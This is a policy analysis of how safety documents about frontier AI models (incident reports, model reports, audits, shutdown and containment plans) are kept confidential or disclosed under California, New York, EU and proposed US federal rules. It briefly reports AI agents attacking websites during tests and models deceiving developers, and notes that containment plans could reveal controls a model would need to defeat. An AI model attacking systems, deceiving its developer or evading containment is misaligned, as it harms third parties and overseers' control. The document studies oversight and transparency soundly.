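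The incident category may also be too narrow. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents under test attacked business and government websites during 2026. SB 53 requires an incident report when certain events cause death or injury, when a catastrophic risk leads to harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack that hurt nobody and caused modest damage might not qualify. The developer would then not have to file an incident report with the state, and the rules on sharing and anonymised reporting would not apply.

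### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and credited SB 53 as its basis. CalMatters, citing City & State New York, reported that legislators would substantially rewrite the Act in 2026, largely to match California's language. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

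The California committee's September analysis compares SB 53 with the RAISE bill as it stood before the rewrite. Both bills required a safety framework and incident reports. New York's bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and protected contractors as well as employees who reported problems. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. It did not require a transparency report for each released model.

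These differences affect confidentiality even though none of them is a confidentiality rule. A company writing an incident report after three days will know less than it would after 15, so the report will contain more guesses and the company will have more reason to want it kept private. A regulator could keep the first report confidential for a short period and publish a corrected version later. Protecting contractors would also let outside evaluators challenge redactions without risking retaliation.

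Illinois has followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53.

A document's protection can differ among the three states even where their laws use similar wording. SB 53 exempts reports from California's records law, but that exemption does not cover requests to agencies in New York or Illinois. To keep an incident report confidential after sending it to all three states, a developer needs an exemption or a successful confidentiality claim in each, because a release by any one of them makes the report public everywhere. The same applies to published frameworks and to any audit reports that a state collects. If one state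 allowed fewer redactions than the others, readers across the country could use the version published there. The states could prevent accidental conflicts by defining each part of a report the same way, including an audit's findings and supporting evidence.

### Auditors and the documents they produce

Amendments to SB 53 that the committee proposed in July 2025 would have required large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2030, but the bill's September version dropped this requirement. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-recognised "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register.

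According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, although having one can help reduce its legal liability. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors must not have interests that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must cover the audit's scope and objectives, its results with supporting documentation, and measures to correct any problems.

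These rules cover who may audit, what the report contains and how long the auditor keeps it. Requiring the auditor to keep a report does not give the public a right to read it. The Public Records Act covers records held by public bodies, so it does not apply to a report held only by the auditor and its client. If the state obtained a copy, SB 53's exemption would not automatically apply, because an audit report is not one of the three kinds of document it exempts. Officials would need another exemption to withhold the report.

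The required contents of audit reports would still make a category scheme easier to write, because they give the reports the beginnings of a common structure, like that of a medicines dossier. A later rule could make the scope, conclusions and corrective measures public while keeping test tasks and details of unrepaired weaknesses confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state Assembly member behind the auditor legislation, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they examine. Publishing the scope and conclusions would help with this problem, because outsiders can judge whether an auditor was too lenient only if they can see what it tested and concluded.

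On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened under the executive order. The recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also expand incident reporting, require verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes them as recommendations for legislation, so they do not yet bind developers.

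If the legislature requires test reports and containment plans that SB 53 does not list, it will have to decide whether they are confidential. A containment plan would need to be divided into public and confidential parts more carefully than an incident report. The public has good reason to know whether a developer can shut down its model and whether an outsider has confirmed this. But the plan might also reveal the controls that an attacker, or the model itself, would have to defeat.

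## The European Union: AI model reports and the right of access to documents

California's officials receive short summaries in confidence, while the public reads documents that developers have redacted themselves. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code send officials a long report on each of their most advanced models, usually without redactions. They promise to publish only a summary, and only under certain conditions. People in the EU can ask the European Commission for the full report under the general law on access to documents. As of early December 2026, no court or Ombudsman appears to have issued a decision on such a request. A dispute over a similar report from the social media platform X suggests how the Commission might respond.

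The duties come from the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could seriously damage public health, safety or society across the EU. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other way, and has made no promise under the Code to publish anything.

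### What the AI Office receives

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to write a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing, for example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The report is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

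The report describes how the developer built the model and how it intends the model to behave. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, the tasks and scoring method, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the Office judge for itself whether a score means what the developer claims. The developer also describes its safeguards and their limitations, its protection against theft, and, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

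The developer must also justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This part of the report comes close to a safety case, which California does not require. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. The same event could also trigger a review of the report's confidentiality, but the Code does not use it that way.

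The Model Report is one of several documents the Office can receive.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | Redactions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a frontier AI framework | Within five business days of the developer's internal approval | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | Only those that national security law requires |
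| Serious incident report | First version within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Those needed to comply with other EU law |
| Detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Not specified |

The developer may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must provide an interim report without delay, with the justification for the release and any information about important changes in the wider risks. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the full report at least every six months.

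Two provisions could leave gaps in the Office's copy. If a government classified the result of a test, a developer subject to that government's secrecy laws might have to remove the result. The Code also requires reports from outside evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract could keep an evaluator's report from the Office. The developer would still have to report the relevant results, but the Office would depend on the developer's version.

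### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2 of the Code commits signatories to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

The words "if and insofar as necessary" leave the developer to decide whether to publish and how much. A developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risks itself. A researcher could answer that outsiders may find a testing mistake that the Office missed, or that businesses building on the model need to know which risks remain.

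The researcher's reading fits the rest of the Code better. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code also exempts developers from the publication requirement if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. That exemption would have little purpose if developers seldom had to publish anything. But even the broader reading requires only a summary, and the measure sets no deadline for it.

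The developer may remove anything that would undermine its safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which is a broader category than the trade secrets that California allows developers to redact. Unlike California's law, Measure 10.2 does not require the developer to describe and justify each redaction, so a reader of a European summary may not know that the developer left out a test.

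The EU's arrangement has a large advantage over California's because officials can compare the summary with the complete report. If a developer published only its reassuring results, the AI Office would have the evidence to challenge it. The Office would still need to decide that the missing results were necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and the Code gives no test for this.

The Commission could clarify the measure through guidance. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting another part of the Code. The report explains how companies should divide responsibility for managing risk among boards, executives and other staff. The Commission does not appear to have published comparable guidance on Measure 10.2 by early December.

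### The AI Act's confidentiality duties

Article 53(7) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality duties in Article 78 to the documentation that all general-purpose model developers provide under Article 53. Article 55(3) does the same for the extra documentation on models with systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues repeat the point in the Code, so the AI Office must handle Model Reports in line with Article 78.

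Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify them, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It does not stop a developer from publishing its own report. The protected interests include trade secrets and confidential business information and, under Recital 167, public and national security, the effective implementation of the Act, and the integrity of legal proceedings. A passage explaining how to get around a model's safeguards could therefore qualify for protection even if it had no commercial value.

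Article 78 creates a general duty of confidentiality but does not sort information into categories. Apart from source code and classified information, it lists interests to protect, and officials must work out which material affects them. An official reading a Model Report therefore cannot tell from Article 78 whether a test score is confidential. The EU's food law, by contrast, lists the items a company may ask to keep secret.

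The duty still allows some sharing. The European Commission can let members of the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office see documents obtained from developers, with regard to the protection of trade secrets (European Commission, 2025). Under the EU AI Act, the Commission and EU countries may also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. Such an agreement would have to address the foreign regulator's own disclosure law, such as FOIA in the United States.

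Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies, on the grounds that authorities can disclose information only when this is "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access merely by asserting that something is secret. The first claim misreads the Act, which uses "strictly necessary" to limit the data that authorities may request. The second is more persuasive, because Article 78 does not require a company to support a claim of secrecy with evidence when it files a document. The AI Office may therefore hold hundreds of pages without knowing which passages the developer considers sensitive.

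### Requesting the full report

Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and Union law includes Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents. If a researcher in Lisbon asked the Commission for the full Model Report on the model that finds software flaws, the Commission would normally have 15 working days to answer. It would consult the developer unless it was already clear whether the report should be released. If the Commission refused, the researcher could ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court.

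The Commission must first hold the report, because the right covers only documents that an institution has drawn up or received. The Code requires a developer to give the AI Office "access" to the Model Report, which the developer can do through a secure channel. If officials read the report on the developer's system and kept no copy, the Commission might argue that it did not hold the document. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes how, in December 2024, the Commission narrowed its working definition of documents it "holds". A channel that leaves a copy with the Commission would avoid the question.

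If the Commission holds the report, it has to consider the exceptions to the right of access. Three are especially relevant here.

The exception for commercial interests could cover the training method or the developer's plans for the next six months. The exception for inspections, investigations and audits could cover material whose release would interfere with the AI Office's enquiries. Neither applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The researcher would need to show a need for this particular information. For example, hospitals might be using the model and have no other way to tell which attacks it might make easier.

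The exception for public security applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If releasing a working method of attack would endanger the public, the Commission must withhold it, however useful it might be to researchers. The Regulation thus already treats information hazards more strictly than commercial secrets. When an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest, so one dangerous test task would not justify withholding the whole report.

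### Whether the Commission could presume the report confidential

A general presumption of confidentiality would let the Commission skip this examination. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the EU's judges have accepted such presumptions for procedures on state aid, mergers, cartels and infringements of EU law by member states. In December 2024 the Commission went further and added a list of categories of documents it presumes confidential to its own rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024, annex).

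Privacy International reports that the list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies. An internal briefing said the list codified existing case law, but cited no judgment establishing a presumption for either Act. Privacy International does not mention AI Act procedures. Even if the list omits them, the Commission might still use a presumption, because its internal guidance says that it refuses access without individual assessment in several kinds of ongoing procedure for which the courts have "not (yet)" approved one.

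The case for presuming a Model Report confidential is weak when the developer has merely filed it as the Code requires. The presumptions that judges have approved generally protected the file of an ongoing procedure, and a routine report arrives before the Commission has opened any case against the developer. The Code also expects developers to publish summaries of these reports, which is hard to reconcile with treating everything in them as secret. The Commission could still examine each report individually, because the judges in the 2020 medicines cases confirmed that an institution may always do so.

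A presumption of confidentiality becomes more plausible once the Commission opens formal proceedings. The report may then be part of a case file, and separate rules limit what even the accused developer may see of that file. Opening an investigation could therefore make a report harder to obtain when people have more reason to want it.

In a similar case, the Commission refused a request for X's full risk assessment report. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, and X had published its assessment with redactions. According to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026), the Commission argued that release could undermine its ongoing investigation of X and harm the company's commercial interests.

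The European Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry in September 2024, and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, later recommended that the Commission reconsider. The Commission did not follow her recommendation. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports her decision of 7 May 2026, in which she criticised the Commission for relying on a general presumption instead of assessing the report individually. She wanted the widest possible public access, including to the parts X had redacted.

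The report in the Ombudsman's inquiry closely resembles a Model Report, since in both cases a company assesses its own product's risks, gives officials the full version and may publish a reduced one. But the Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission, and the inquiry took about 20 months, during which a developer could have replaced its model several times. The decision also did not settle which redactions were justified, because the Ombudsman mainly criticised the Commission for never examining the report individually.

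In 2024 Privacy International asked the Commission for documents from merger cases. The Commission applied a blanket presumption of confidentiality and refused everything, including the group's own correspondence with the Commission. The Ombudsman could not take the complaint because the group is not based in the EU, but she opened an inquiry into the wider practice on her own initiative.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, has challenged the December 2024 rules directly. It first filed a *Request for internal review under Title IV of the Aarhus Regulation*, then went to court after the Commission kept the rules. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) dates the court action to 22 September 2025. Even if the court rules against the list, the Commission could still argue for a presumption in an individual case, as it did before the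 list existed.

Earlier requests about AI mostly concerned lawmaking. In 2023 a campaign group asked for the trade department's documents on the proposed AI Act and received no reply within the time allowed. The European Ombudsman closed that case after the Commission granted wider access. The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) reports that a second complaint, about four partly withheld documents on the same proposal, also ended in a settlement. Another person used the website AsktheEU to request the names of researchers and other experts who helped draft the Code. People do use the right of access for AI policy, but these requests are a poor guide to how a request for a developer's test results would be handled, because they involved few of the same commercial and security interests.

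### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

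*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients when it announced the requests. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and Arab48 noted that a request does not by itself establish an infringement.

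The replies give the Commission a second set of sensitive documents, some of which may repeat parts of a Model Report. A category scheme would need to cover the same information in both the replies and the report, as with NHTSA's crash reports and its later questions to Tesla.

The Commission has adopted detailed rules on confidential material, but only for proceedings that may lead to a fine. These rules are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to do three things:

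- justify its confidentiality claim for each document or part of a document;
- supply a public version with the redactions clearly marked;
- describe each redaction briefly, without revealing the secret.

If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the company, which has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision setting a date for disclosure. The procedure is case by case, although requiring companies to justify each claim addresses part of the criticism on Oxford Law Blogs.

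Under the same rules, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings to a developer accused of breaking the Act, the developer receives the documents cited in them, with other parties' secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. They may not pass on what they read or use it for another purpose. If one of these advisers takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission.

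This shows that the Commission can share a complete safety document with qualified outsiders under strict conditions, rather than having to either publish it or keep it secret, although none of this gives journalists or researchers access. The AI Office already involves outside scientists, and could let researchers independent of the developer check a Model Report on similar terms.

The procedure for public versions could also be useful when a developer files a routine Model Report. Developers do not have to supply a public version at that point, so if somebody requested the report, the Commission would have to start consulting and redacting from the beginning. Food companies already submit a public version with an application if they want anything kept confidential. Requiring the same of AI developers would add work for each report, but a developer that publishes a summary has to decide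 what to leave out anyway.

### Arguments over disclosure

Companies' main objection is that a trade secret loses its value once competitors know it. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* makes this argument on their behalf, describing a conflict between the AI Act's disclosure duties and the secrecy on which trade secrets depend. The objection is strongest against publishing the parts of a Model Report that cover training techniques, new architectures and future plans, and weaker against publishing the finding that a model failed a safety test. That finding could still help a competitor win customers, but the harm comes from customers learning about a defect.

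Developers can also argue that they send the AI Office so much because they trust it to keep the material private. Recital 167 similarly links confidentiality to cooperation. If the Commission released unredacted reports, developers might write more guarded ones. The Code limits how guarded the reports could be, since it specifies the results and samples each must contain, but it cannot make developers volunteer their doubts. The risk of guarded reports is a good reason to protect frank discussion of a model's weaknesses while the developer is fixing them. It is a weaker reason for a general presumption, which would also cover the routine parts of a report.

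Transparency groups focus on the burden of proof. Privacy International argues that a presumption of confidentiality makes requesters prove that documents they have never seen are not confidential. EU Law Analysis calls such presumptions legally problematic under Regulation 1049/2001 and an international convention on environmental information. The criticism applies less to a narrow category, such as instructions for a working attack, than to one such as "everything in the file", because the public can understand from the narrow category's description what it covers and why.

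The groups also distrust how officials write confidentiality rules. Privacy International cites an investigation by Investigate Europe, a journalists' cooperative, into EU rules on the environmental performance of data centres. Microsoft and an industry association had proposed nearly identical amendments to treat each centre's data as confidential commercial information, and the Commission adopted their text almost word for word. Legal experts told the journalists that the clause seemed to conflict with EU transparency rules.

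A list of confidential parts of a Model Report would attract the same kind of lobbying. The Commission could reduce the risk by publishing each proposed entry with the name of whoever suggested it and requiring a reason specific to that entry.

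## United States federal policy: unpublished model reviews and proposed redaction rules

The US federal government reviews new AI models under rules it has not published. By contrast, anyone can read the EU's rules on what Model Reports must contain, although its AI Office keeps the reports themselves from the public. President Donald Trump ordered the US reviews in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would set out what developers must publish and what they may redact. None of the bills was law as of early December 2026.

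### The unpublished framework

The order told agencies to write a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models before wider release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer shared a model with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the group that wrote the framework. Semafor reported that the White House announced on 1 August that the framework was finished, then told a handful of companies that it would not be published.

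The government can keep secret the rules for the review, such as which models it covers, how long it can last and how a developer can object to the result. It can also keep secret the material that the review collects or produces, such as test results and descriptions of a model's weaknesses. A category scheme can make much of this material confidential, but the scheme itself has to be public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, withholds drawings of reactor buildings but publishes the guidance that lists which drawings it withholds.

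De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a similar distinction. She points out that export control rules have included public technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, for decades, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could therefore work out whether the rules applied to them. For AI reviews, she would classify specific technical findings but publish the existence, duration and outcome of the process, along with yearly statistics.

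Events in June made the missing rules more worrying. On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes, and it did not fully lift the controls until 30 June. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, but that no criteria for choosing those organisations had been published. She adds that the administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

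Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Publishing the tests could lead developers to train their models to pass them, and might show foreign governments what the NSA can detect. Those are good reasons to withhold the test tasks, and perhaps the exact level of ability that triggers a review. They don't justify withholding the time limit or the appeal procedure, neither of which would help anyone attack a computer system. The argument that nobody needs to read a voluntary framework, because it binds nobody, was less convincing after June, when the government had shown that it could take a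 model off the market by other means.

### A request for the rules

In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), filed on 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The group also asked which companies were taking part or had been considered, and what legal authority the government relied on. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for cybersecurity information that the administration launched in July. It argued that, without these records, the public could not tell whether officials were making such decisions lawfully or for political or financial reasons.

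The group did not ask for any developer's evaluation report, and Exemption 4 is a poor fit for a framework that officials wrote themselves. To withhold the framework, the agencies would need another exemption, such as the one for properly classified national security information. Even then, they would have to release any part they could reasonably separate from the classified passages.

The list of participating companies is a less clear case. A developer might argue that it told the government in confidence that it was taking part, and that its plans for a new model are commercial information. That would be hard to argue if the developer had advertised its participation, and Semafor reported that officials were planning a public event to promote the framework.

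### How volunteering affects protection

A developer that joins the programme may hand over documents as well as access to the model. Since *Argus Leader*, volunteered documents no longer get an easier test under Exemption 4 than required ones, so much depends on whether the government promised secrecy. Any such promise may be in a framework that only invited companies have seen, so a researcher who wants a developer's safety documents cannot know whether the government promised secrecy or gave notice that it would publish some of them. Publishing the confidentiality terms would answer that question for every participant without revealing anything about a model.

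An agency that cannot compel developers to take part also has a reason to accept whatever secrecy terms they ask for, because they can leave. Carmakers' lack of interest in AV STEP showed how easily a voluntary programme can fail when companies dislike its terms.

If a developer gives the government access to a model rather than a report, Exemption 4 would probably not cover the results of tests that NSA staff run themselves, so the government would have to rely mainly on classification to keep them secret. The developer would then have little say over whether the results became public, and might not be allowed to publish them itself.

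The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would end the voluntary arrangement. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers could then no longer make secrecy a condition of taking part.

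### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The most detailed federal proposal on redactions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill resembles California's SB 53 in many respects but would give the federal regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, much more unredacted material.

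Some duties would apply to every frontier developer, and others only to "large" ones, which over the previous three years had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The table shows who would see each document.

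| Document in the proposed bill | What the public would see | What the Under Secretary would receive | FOIA exemption in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Full text, less redactions | Unredacted copy if the developer redacts anything | None |
| Transparency report on a new model | Full text, less redactions; sometimes delayed | Unredacted copy if the developer redacts anything | None |
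| Yearly audit of compliance with the framework | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report, and arguably an unredacted copy | None |
| Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | No individual reports | Full report or summary | None |
| Verification organisation's assessment | Summary and redacted report | Full report | Yes |

Section 4(f) would let a developer redact its publications on the same grounds as California's law, and also to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term the bill does not define. A safety case is largely an account of such mechanisms, so a developer could use this ground to remove almost any passage explaining why a model is safe. Section 4(f) also omits California's requirement that redactions be necessary for one of the listed purposes, although the bill's separate rule for verification organisations' assessments allows redactions "only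 to the extent reasonably necessary".

As in California, the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed text for at least five years. It would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which would fix the main weakness of SB 53. Failing to comply could cost any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill would let developers delay publishing a transparency report if they supplied a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". For example, a developer might give a new model only to a few companies that protect power grids. It would send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those companies received the model, and publish it when anyone first received the model without such obligations. That first unrestricted release is a clear review trigger because officials can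 check whether it has happened. But the bill sets no maximum delay, so if a model only ever went to approved users, its report might never become public.

Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and large developers would normally send summaries of risk from internal use every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know could read them, though state attorneys general could also choose to receive them. Congress and the President would get a yearly report of anonymised totals, starting by January 2028.

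### The records exemption that covers only one section

Limiting which staff can read a report does not clearly exempt it from a FOIA request. The bill's only FOIA exemption, section 5(r), covers the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under section 5, which deals with verification organisations. The incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted copies are submitted under section 4, which has no such exemption.

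If somebody requested one of these section 4 documents, Commerce would need an existing FOIA exemption to withhold it. Exemption 4 would fit poorly where the developer had removed a passage for public safety, because an account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack might be dangerous without being commercial. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. The developer could lawfully remove the passage from its website, then have to send it to an agency with a weaker legal basis for keeping it secret. Commerce might be able to classify some of this material, but only if the material met the government's classification standards.

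California dealt with this problem by exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law entirely. Congress could, for example, exempt only the passages that a developer had properly redacted under section 4(f). The public could then still request the date of an incident or a finding that a developer broke its own framework.

One advantage of having no exemption is that a journalist who doubted a redaction in a framework could ask Commerce for the unredacted copy and sue if it refused, so a judge might examine the reason. Section 5(r) prevents this for assessments by verification organisations. The bill instead provides a review that only officials can start, though a researcher could ask them to. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review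 it and could read the full report in private. This would be much faster than most FOIA suits. A developer that had removed too much could face the same daily penalty of up to $1 million.

Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statute that exempts records from disclosure to cite Exemption 3 specifically, but section 5(r) cites only FOIA as a whole. A court might well decide that Congress's intention was plain enough, but adding the correct citation would avoid the dispute. Section 5(r) also does not mention state records laws, so a copy held by a state attorney general could be open to requests under that state's rules.

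### Who would see the full audit

Section 4(c) would require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would see unredacted materials, and its report would describe any material departures from the framework. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It would then send the redacted report to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general.

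This is hard to reconcile with section 4(f), which covers any report a developer publishes under section 4. If the developer redacted the audit report, section 4(f) would require it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Yet section 4(c) also gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access on request to a version "redacted consistent with subsection (f)".

One way to reconcile sections 4(c) and 4(f) is to apply both, so that the Under Secretary would get the redacted version under 4(c) and the full one under 4(f), while the Attorney General would get only the redacted one. A developer could reply that section 4(c) should prevail over the general rule because it deals specifically with audits. On that reading, a developer could remove an auditor's criticism by calling it a description of the company's risk-prevention mechanisms, and the regulator would not see the removed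 text.

Applying both provisions makes better sense of the bill, because section 4(f) makes no exception for audits and nobody has a stronger claim to read them than the regulator. But the right of access on request would then add almost nothing, since the developer must already have sent officials the redacted report. The drafters may have meant to write "unredacted". The matching provision for verification organisations gives both officials access to the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. Congress could remove the doubt by using the same words in section 4(c), which would also let the Attorney General read the full audit before deciding whether to sue.

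### Room for categories in the regulations

Section 3(e) comes closest to authorising a category scheme. It would let the Under Secretary make rules on the format of publications and reports, the procedure for redactions, and the standards for justifying them. The Under Secretary could use the power over format to require separate headings for test results, methods and test tasks, much as the standard medicines dossier separates toxicology from manufacturing. The rules on justification could then differ by heading. For example, a developer might only need to name the type of attack involved in a withheld test task, but would have to explain how a withheld result could help an attacker.

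The Under Secretary could not use this power to add a new ground for redaction or to exempt a document from FOIA. Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may" make these rules but does not have to. Without them, each developer would decide for itself what justification was sufficient. Any rules would have to go through public consultation, so outsiders could object to particular categories before they took effect. The bill requires a yearly review of the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks but sets no timetable for reviewing the redaction rules. Tests can change as quickly as those requirements, so the yearly review could also cover the redaction rules.

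The bill would also reduce secrecy about the government's own decisions. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that the Secretary found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the executive branch would have no other way to do so on that ground. The Secretary would have to publish each final order, with justified redactions, and the order would state the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order, which could last up to 45 days, would go to Congress within three days but need not be published. Even so, companies and the public would know far more about the government's reasons than they did for the June order to Anthropic.

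### The revised bill and its rivals

The July text is unlikely to be the final one. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. But Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

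Targeted News Service recorded that Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the bill text to follow. The text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The revision would allow state laws that are more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting. Developers would also face disclosure and audit duties when they use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

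Leaving stricter state laws in force would affect what developers can redact, even if section 4(f) stayed the same. A developer might be allowed to redact a passage about risk-prevention mechanisms under federal law but have to publish it under California's narrower list of permitted redactions. This assumes that a law requiring more disclosure would count as more protective, which the final text should make clear.

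The new disclosures about AI-built models would be difficult to sort into public and confidential material. Officials and the public have strong reason to know how much of the work people still supervise, but a full description of the process would reveal some of a developer's most valuable training methods. A rule could make the degree of human supervision public and keep the technical process confidential.

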